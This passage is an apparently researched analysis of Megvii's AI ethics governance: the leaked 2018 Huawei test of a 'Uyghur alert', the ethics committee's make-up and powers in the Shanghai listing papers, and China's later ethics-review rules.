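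- the European patent authorities' refusal to accept an AI system as an inventor
- a smart speaker that told a British woman to stab herself
- headbands said to measure the concentration of primary school pupils in Zhejiang
- California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras
- a Chinese face-swapping app with sweeping claims on its users' images
- a lawsuit against a Hangzhou wildlife park that made annual pass holders submit to facial recognition
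- fatal and other crashes of cars on automatic driving systems
- software that could write fake news in bulk
- a Stanford study that inferred sexual orientation from photographs
- the loss of repetitive jobs to AI

The institute presented the list as the most contentious and representative cases of recent years, but none of the ten involved Megvii. It left out the September picture of Megvii's classroom software, the reports of Uyghur recognition and the American blacklist. Megvii was trying to sell shares and had obvious reasons to omit them.

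Even so, two of the chosen cases were closely related to Megvii's business. The institute relayed press comment that use of the headbands should be entirely voluntary and that the data should belong to the individual. By that standard, the attention cameras in Nanjing would have needed each student's agreement. In its discussion of the Stanford study, the institute quoted the psychologist Nick Rule, who warned of disaster if people began to judge others by their appearance, and the head of the American facial recognition company Kairos, who asked whether society needed to know everything that AI could reveal about a person. Megvii had therefore published, under its own name, an argument against inferring sensitive traits from faces that applied to one of its own products eleven months later.

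### The Huawei test

On 8 December 2020 IPVM and The Washington Post published a report that Huawei had marked confidential, which IPVM had found on Huawei's website through a Google search. The report, dated 8 January 2018, covered an interoperability test, which checks whether one company's software works on another's equipment. Huawei supplied the cameras, servers, storage, network and cloud platform, and Megvii supplied "dynamic" facial recognition software, which works on moving crowds. The system ran on graphics processors from the American company Nvidia.

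Huawei verified dozens of what the report calls basic functions of Megvii's software. One was "Uyghur alert", which was recorded as passed. The software also passed a test of whether it could determine ethnicity, as part of a feature that estimates traits from a face. Harwell and Dou (2020) reported in The Washington Post that the system could estimate the age, sex and ethnicity of each person in a crowd. In a CNBC interview that The Standard republished, IPVM's president, John Honovich, said Megvii's software would generate an alert and pass it to Huawei's system, where the people watching, such as police, could respond.

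The report shows that in early 2018 Megvii had software with a function named for one ethnic group, and that Huawei listed this function among the basic ones. Passing such a test does not show that the software recognised Uyghurs accurately. The published accounts give no error rate, and Honovich doubted that ethnic recognition worked well even in good conditions. The accounts also do not identify any police force that used this system. IPVM found that Huawei's online marketplace offered a Megvii facial recognition product and mentioned a joint interoperability test, but it could not link that product to the tested version.

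The document is stronger evidence against Megvii than anything in the accounts of the 2019 New York Times investigation, because it is specific to the company and comes from a business partner with no reason to invent it. Both companies acknowledged that it was real.

Huawei deleted the document after IPVM asked about it. It told IPVM that the report "is simply a test and it has not seen real-world application". A week later it added that it did not "develop or sell systems that identify people by their ethnic group" and was investigating. By then the French footballer Antoine Griezmann had ended his sponsorship deal with Huawei, and a communications executive at its Danish branch had resigned over the story. Megvii told IPVM that its solutions "are not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups" and that its business was about the safety of individuals. It would not discuss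 the document on the record.

### The fairness principle applied to the alert

The test took place about eighteen months before Megvii published the AI Application Criteria, so it cannot show a breach of them. It is still a concrete example for applying the fairness principle, under which developers should minimise systematic biases that "may result from pre-existing biases embedded in data and algorithms".

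If the principle is read as a rule about errors, it would make the alert more accurate without stopping it. Police in the city of Sanmenxia ran 500,000 checks in a month. If one check in a thousand were of a Uyghur, and the software correctly flagged 90 percent of Uyghurs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else, it would produce 450 correct alerts and 4,995 false ones. Removing every error would eliminate the false alerts and add alerts for the 50 Uyghurs the software had missed. The police would then receive 500 correct alerts, and the Uyghurs targeted by the function would be worse off than before.

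The fairness principle can also be read more broadly. An alert for one ethnic group treats that group differently by design, which in ordinary speech is a systematic bias in the algorithm. The phrase "may result from" can also cover deliberate biases. A committee that wanted to forbid the alert could have relied on this reading, or on the integrity principle's promise to follow generally accepted ethical principles. But the fairness principle does not require a ban, and a manager who wanted to keep the alert could have defended it as accurate.

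The accountability principle fits the events of December 2020 better, because it was in force by then and Megvii had called for prompt acknowledgement of any "negative impact" of AI products. Megvii could argue that a test without a deployment had no impact to acknowledge. Even so, it was easy for Megvii to say whether the alert was still in its software, when it had been removed if not, and whether any customer had ever received it.

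Instead Megvii repeated, almost word for word, the denial it had issued in May 2019, before the criteria existed. The denial is in the present tense, so it could be true if Megvii had dropped the function after 2018. It could also be true in a narrow sense of "designed", in which a general product does not target an ethnic group just because one of its functions does. But as a description of the software that Huawei tested, it is false on any natural reading.

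Megvii did not tell IPVM that the AI Ethics Committee had investigated the alert or would do so, and published accounts of its response mention no internal inquiry, whereas Huawei promised one. The committee may have advised management in private. But sixteen months after Megvii announced the committee, a document the company accepted as real raised the kind of problem such a body exists to address, and the company publicly gave the same answer it had given before the committee existed.

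## From the Shanghai listing papers to required ethics reviews, 2021 to 2026

On 28 December 2020, twenty days after the Huawei report came out, Megvii's shareholders appointed three independent directors. The company was preparing to sell depositary receipts, each representing one share, on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. To list there, Megvii had to write a long prospectus and answer the exchange's questions in writing. These listing papers are the fullest public record of the AI Ethics Committee.

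### Three directors

The draft prospectus, Megvii's *首次公开发行存托凭证并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2021), describes a board of nine: the three founders, three directors nominated by Ant, Alibaba and a state-owned investor, and the three independent directors. All members of the board's five committees were directors.

| Committee | Chair | Other members | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Cai Manli | Kuang Ziping, Liu Qiao | Financial reporting and internal controls |
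| Remuneration | Kuang Ziping | Cai Manli, Yin Qi | Pay of directors and senior managers |
| Nomination | Kuang Ziping | Liu Qiao, Yin Qi | Advice on appointing directors |
| Corporate governance | Kuang Ziping | Liu Qiao, Cai Manli | Shareholders' interests and listing rules |
| AI ethics | Yin Qi | Liu Qiao, Kuang Ziping | Supervising how the company carries out its core technology principles |

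The AI Ethics Committee was the only one of the five committees chaired by an executive. Companies usually keep executives off the audit committee, as Megvii did, because they would be checking their own work. The same objection applies to Yin chairing the ethics committee, since as chief executive he was responsible for the products it was meant to supervise. But he could also act on the committee's advice at once, and Liu and Kuang could have outvoted him if the committee decided by simple majority.

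Liu is an economist and dean of Peking University's Guanghua School of Management. Kuang trained in computer science and runs the venture capital firm Qiming, whose funds owned about 0.6 percent of Megvii. Kuang's own indirect stake was 0.0035 percent. Neither man's biography in the prospectus mentions work on ethics, law or human rights.

Liu had other ties to Megvii, which named the Guanghua School as a partner of its AI governance institute and paid him 175,400 yuan in 2020. He was a director for only the last four days of that year, so he had presumably done earlier work for the company. These ties are modest and do not show that either man would have approved a harmful product. But both were directors with a duty to the company, and the committee no longer had anyone from outside the board.

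### Three meetings

In question 20 of its first round, the exchange asked how Megvii organised its work on AI ethics, what its core principles and internal controls were, and how it carried them out. Megvii replied that the committee had met three times in 2020 and had discussed data compliance, data governance and plans for putting "product values" (产品价值观) into practice.

Megvii did not report any decisions from the meetings, name a product or customer the committee had considered, or say who attended. "Product values" could cover almost anything, including the Uyghur alert, but the other two subjects are routine for any company that handles personal data.

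The committee's membership in 2020 is also unclear, but it probably differed from the membership given in the prospectus. Liu and Kuang joined the board on 28 December, so they were not yet directors when the committee met that year, unless it met in the last four days of December. Other people may have held their seats, or the two men may have served on the committee before they joined the board.

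There is better evidence that the meetings took place. CITIC Securities, the bank sponsoring the listing, told the exchange that it had read the committee's minutes. A sponsor can be made to compensate investors for false statements in a prospectus, so it had reason to check. CITIC concluded that Megvii had effective internal controls on AI ethics and followed the industry's ethical norms. That conclusion deserves less weight than its statement about the minutes, because CITIC was also the lead underwriter, with a financial interest in the sale, and cited no case in which the controls had changed anything.

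### Ethics procedures

Megvii made the committee responsible for applying ethics in four areas: research, product engineering, customers and sales channels, and internal operations. The most promising procedure was in product engineering, where Megvii described a risk assessment that would begin when a product was still an idea. It would cover, among other things, how the data was distributed across groups of people and whether the product's use was fair and free of discrimination.

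A check on how a product is used should clearly catch an ethnic alert, even an accurate one, which the fairness principle in the criteria does not clearly do. But Megvii wrote that it was "actively exploring" (积极探索) such a process, which suggests that the process was not yet routine in 2021. The company gave no example of a product that the process had stopped or changed.

Megvii's main measure for customers was a leaflet, included with its hardware and software, that appealed for the correct use of AI products and invited customers to join in AI governance. The contractual promises described in 2019 at least gave Megvii grounds to act against a customer, which a leaflet does not.

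The route for complaints may have changed too. According to the Hong Kong prospectus, employees could take complaints straight to the committee. In its answers to the Shanghai exchange, Megvii said a compliance department under the company's president handled internal complaints and reports. Both routes may have existed at the same time, but Megvii did not mention the older one when it explained the committee's work to the exchange.

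Data protection was much further developed. Megvii said it trained its software partly on public datasets and partly on pictures of people whom suppliers had recruited and filmed in staged scenes, such as walking through an entrance gate. Those people signed written authorisations. Megvii also described encryption, limits on staff access and a method for scrambling faces as the images were collected.

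These safeguards mostly protected data that Megvii itself held. In City IoT, the customer collected the images and stored them on its own systems. When the exchange asked Megvii to explain how it complied with the rules when its products used personal data, Megvii entered "not applicable" (不适用) for City IoT, treating the handling of people's faces as the customer's responsibility. City IoT brought in 915 million yuan in 2020, about 66 percent of Megvii's total revenue.

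The papers do contain one project that fits the fairness principle well. Megvii's *关于旷视科技有限公司首次公开发行存托凭证并在科创板上市申请文件的审核问询函之回复* (2021), its answers to the exchange's second round of questions, lists an "all races project" (全人种项目) among the company's products for unlocking devices. The name suggests an effort to make face unlocking work equally well for everyone. Megvii spent about 18.7 million yuan on the project between 2017 and 2020. But the work began two years before the criteria, and Megvii justified it by market demand, so it is not evidence that the criteria or the committee changed what the company built.

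The company continued to develop software that estimates traits from faces. Megvii credited one of its research managers with leading work on "face attribute recognition" (人脸属性识别), among other face technologies used in city governance. It did not specify the attributes there. Ethnicity had been one of them in the 2018 Huawei test, and if Megvii had since removed it, that would have been an obvious thing to tell an exchange that was asking about ethics.

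### Voting control

The committee answered to the board, which shareholders elected. Three holding companies, one for each founder, owned 16.83 percent of Megvii's shares but had 70.28 percent of the votes, because their 241.8 million shares carried ten votes each. Other investors had 1,022 million shares with one vote each, and a further 172 million shares, set aside for staff incentives, carried no votes. Selling the planned 253 million new shares would have reduced the founders' portion of the votes only to about 65 percent.

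Yin, whose own stake was 8.21 percent, controlled that block. Under an agreement of 24 May 2019, Tang Wenbin and Yang Mu had to vote with him on the board and at shareholders' meetings, and his view prevailed if the three could not agree. If Yin had rejected a recommendation in the committee, it would have gone to a board where he controlled three of the nine seats and most directors depended on the votes of shareholders, among whom he had dominant voting power.

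Yin's power had one real limit. On five matters, including the appointment and dismissal of independent directors, every share carried a single vote. The founders would have had only about 19 percent of the votes on such a motion if the incentive shares were again not voted. Yin therefore could not have used his extra votes to remove Liu or Kuang for opposing him. The five matters did not include appointments to the ethics committee.

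Before the listing, Megvii's shareholder agreement also gave other investors a say over its largest decisions. Leaving an existing line of business required Yin's approval, two-thirds of the votes attached to the preferred shares, and the support of Alibaba, Ant and the state venture capital fund. The preferred shareholders had agreed not to use their special rights during the listing application and to give them up if it succeeded. Until then, on paper, an ethics committee that wanted Megvii to leave police surveillance would have had to persuade its own chairman and a fund owned by the Chinese state.

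Megvii's finances would have made this even harder. In 2020, its operations used 1.03 billion yuan more cash than they brought in. Giving up even part of City IoT would have been expensive for a company trying to convince investors it had a future.

### What the exchange asked

To answer Question 20, Megvii had to disclose more about the committee than it had before, including the number of meetings. In the question, the exchange referred to a national white paper on AI standards and to a Megvii research project on AI safety and ethics, which aimed to build a platform for data security and privacy. The exchange did not base the question on the accusations against the company.

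The exchange next asked how being on the Entity List affected Megvii's supplies, overseas sales and ability to carry on its business. It did not ask whether the American accusation was true. In its prospectus, Megvii gave the official reason for its inclusion on the list as activities contrary to American foreign policy interests. That passage left out the finding about human rights abuses and did not mention that the dispute was about Uyghurs.

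In its risk factors, Megvii treated ethical problems mainly as a threat to its reputation. It warned that such problems in its own work or its customers' work could attract public attention and damage its image. It also warned that new rules on data and facial recognition might raise its customers' costs.

The exchange sent a second round of seven questions on 11 June 2021, none of them headed ethics. Six concerned staff incentives, the contracts through which the company controlled its Chinese business, the founders, revenue, profit margins and the accounting for research costs. The seventh asked for more checks on shareholders and a shorter, more readable prospectus. In its answers, Megvii acknowledged that the Entity List was one reason it had ended its Hong Kong plan.

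The listing committee approved Megvii's application on 9 September 2021. According to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *科创板上市委2021年第66次审议会议结果公告* (2021), the committee asked Megvii about its technical competitiveness, given that its main customers changed often and were not leaders in their industries, and about protection for investors in mainland China. The committee required no further work on either question.

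The exchange's priorities reflect its role of protecting investors, and they limit what its approval can show. The exchange established that Megvii had an ethics committee and that the sponsor had seen the committee's minutes, but not whether the committee had ever objected to a sale.

### The Shanghai application and later US measures

After the exchange approved the share sale, the securities regulator still had to register it. Gao reports in *Alibaba-Backed AI startup Megvii revives IPO plans in Shanghai after setbacks* that the process was suspended in March 2023 and restarted that July, after Megvii updated its financial information. By then, Megvii had waited 22 months for registration. It withdrew the application in late 2024, so it again avoided the regular public reporting that comes with a listing.

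The United States added to its restrictions on Megvii in December 2021, three months after the Shanghai approval, when the Treasury put it on a list of companies whose publicly traded securities Americans may not buy. Megvii had no listed shares, so the immediate effect was small, but the ban would have kept American investors out of the Shanghai sale. In January 2024 the Pentagon added Megvii to its list of Chinese military companies, then removed it a year later. This did not lift the Treasury's ban or the Commerce Department's export restrictions, which rest on separate decisions.

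Yin had chaired the ethics committee in 2021, and its recommendations would have needed his agreement. As the listing failed, he took on other work. In November 2024 he became chairman of Lifan Technology, a Chongqing vehicle maker that soon renamed itself Qianli Technology, and in January 2026 he also became chairman of the AI developer StepFun.

### China's ethics review rules

When Megvii created its committee, no general Chinese rule required an AI company to have one. In 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued trial measures on science and technology ethics review, which have been in force since 1 December of that year. The measures require companies, universities and other organisations working in AI, medicine or the life sciences to set up an ethics review committee if their research touches on ethically sensitive areas.

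Such a committee needs at least seven members, including experts in the relevant technology, ethics and law, people of both sexes, and people from outside the organisation. The committee reviews a project before it starts, and in a full review at least two-thirds of the members present must approve it. For work on data and algorithms, members must consider whether data is handled lawfully and whether the system is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable. They must also conduct follow-up reviews of approved projects, normally at least once a year.

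Megvii's committee as described in 2021 would not have met these requirements. It had three members, all men, none with a stated background in ethics or law. Liu and Kuang might have counted as outsiders because they were not employees, but they sat on the company's board. To comply, Megvii would have had to enlarge the committee or set up another. The larger difference is that Megvii's directors supervised principles in general, whereas a committee under the 2023 measures has to approve or reject particular projects.

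Yin was in a good position to anticipate the rules. In 2021, Megvii told the Shanghai exchange that he belonged to the AI subcommittee of the national science and technology ethics commission. The company was also helping to draft national standards on facial recognition data and AI risk.

In August 2025 the industry ministry and other departments published draft measures specifically for AI. Under the draft, committees would examine, among other things, whether a system is fair and explainable and whether someone can be held responsible for it. Because it was a draft for public comment, it did not bind any company.

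Even the binding measures of 2023 would leave much of Megvii's business outside review. They cover research and development, which could include a new ethnicity classifier but would not obviously include selling finished software to another police force. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by outside experts. The list of these projects does not name facial recognition, though it includes algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety is at stake.
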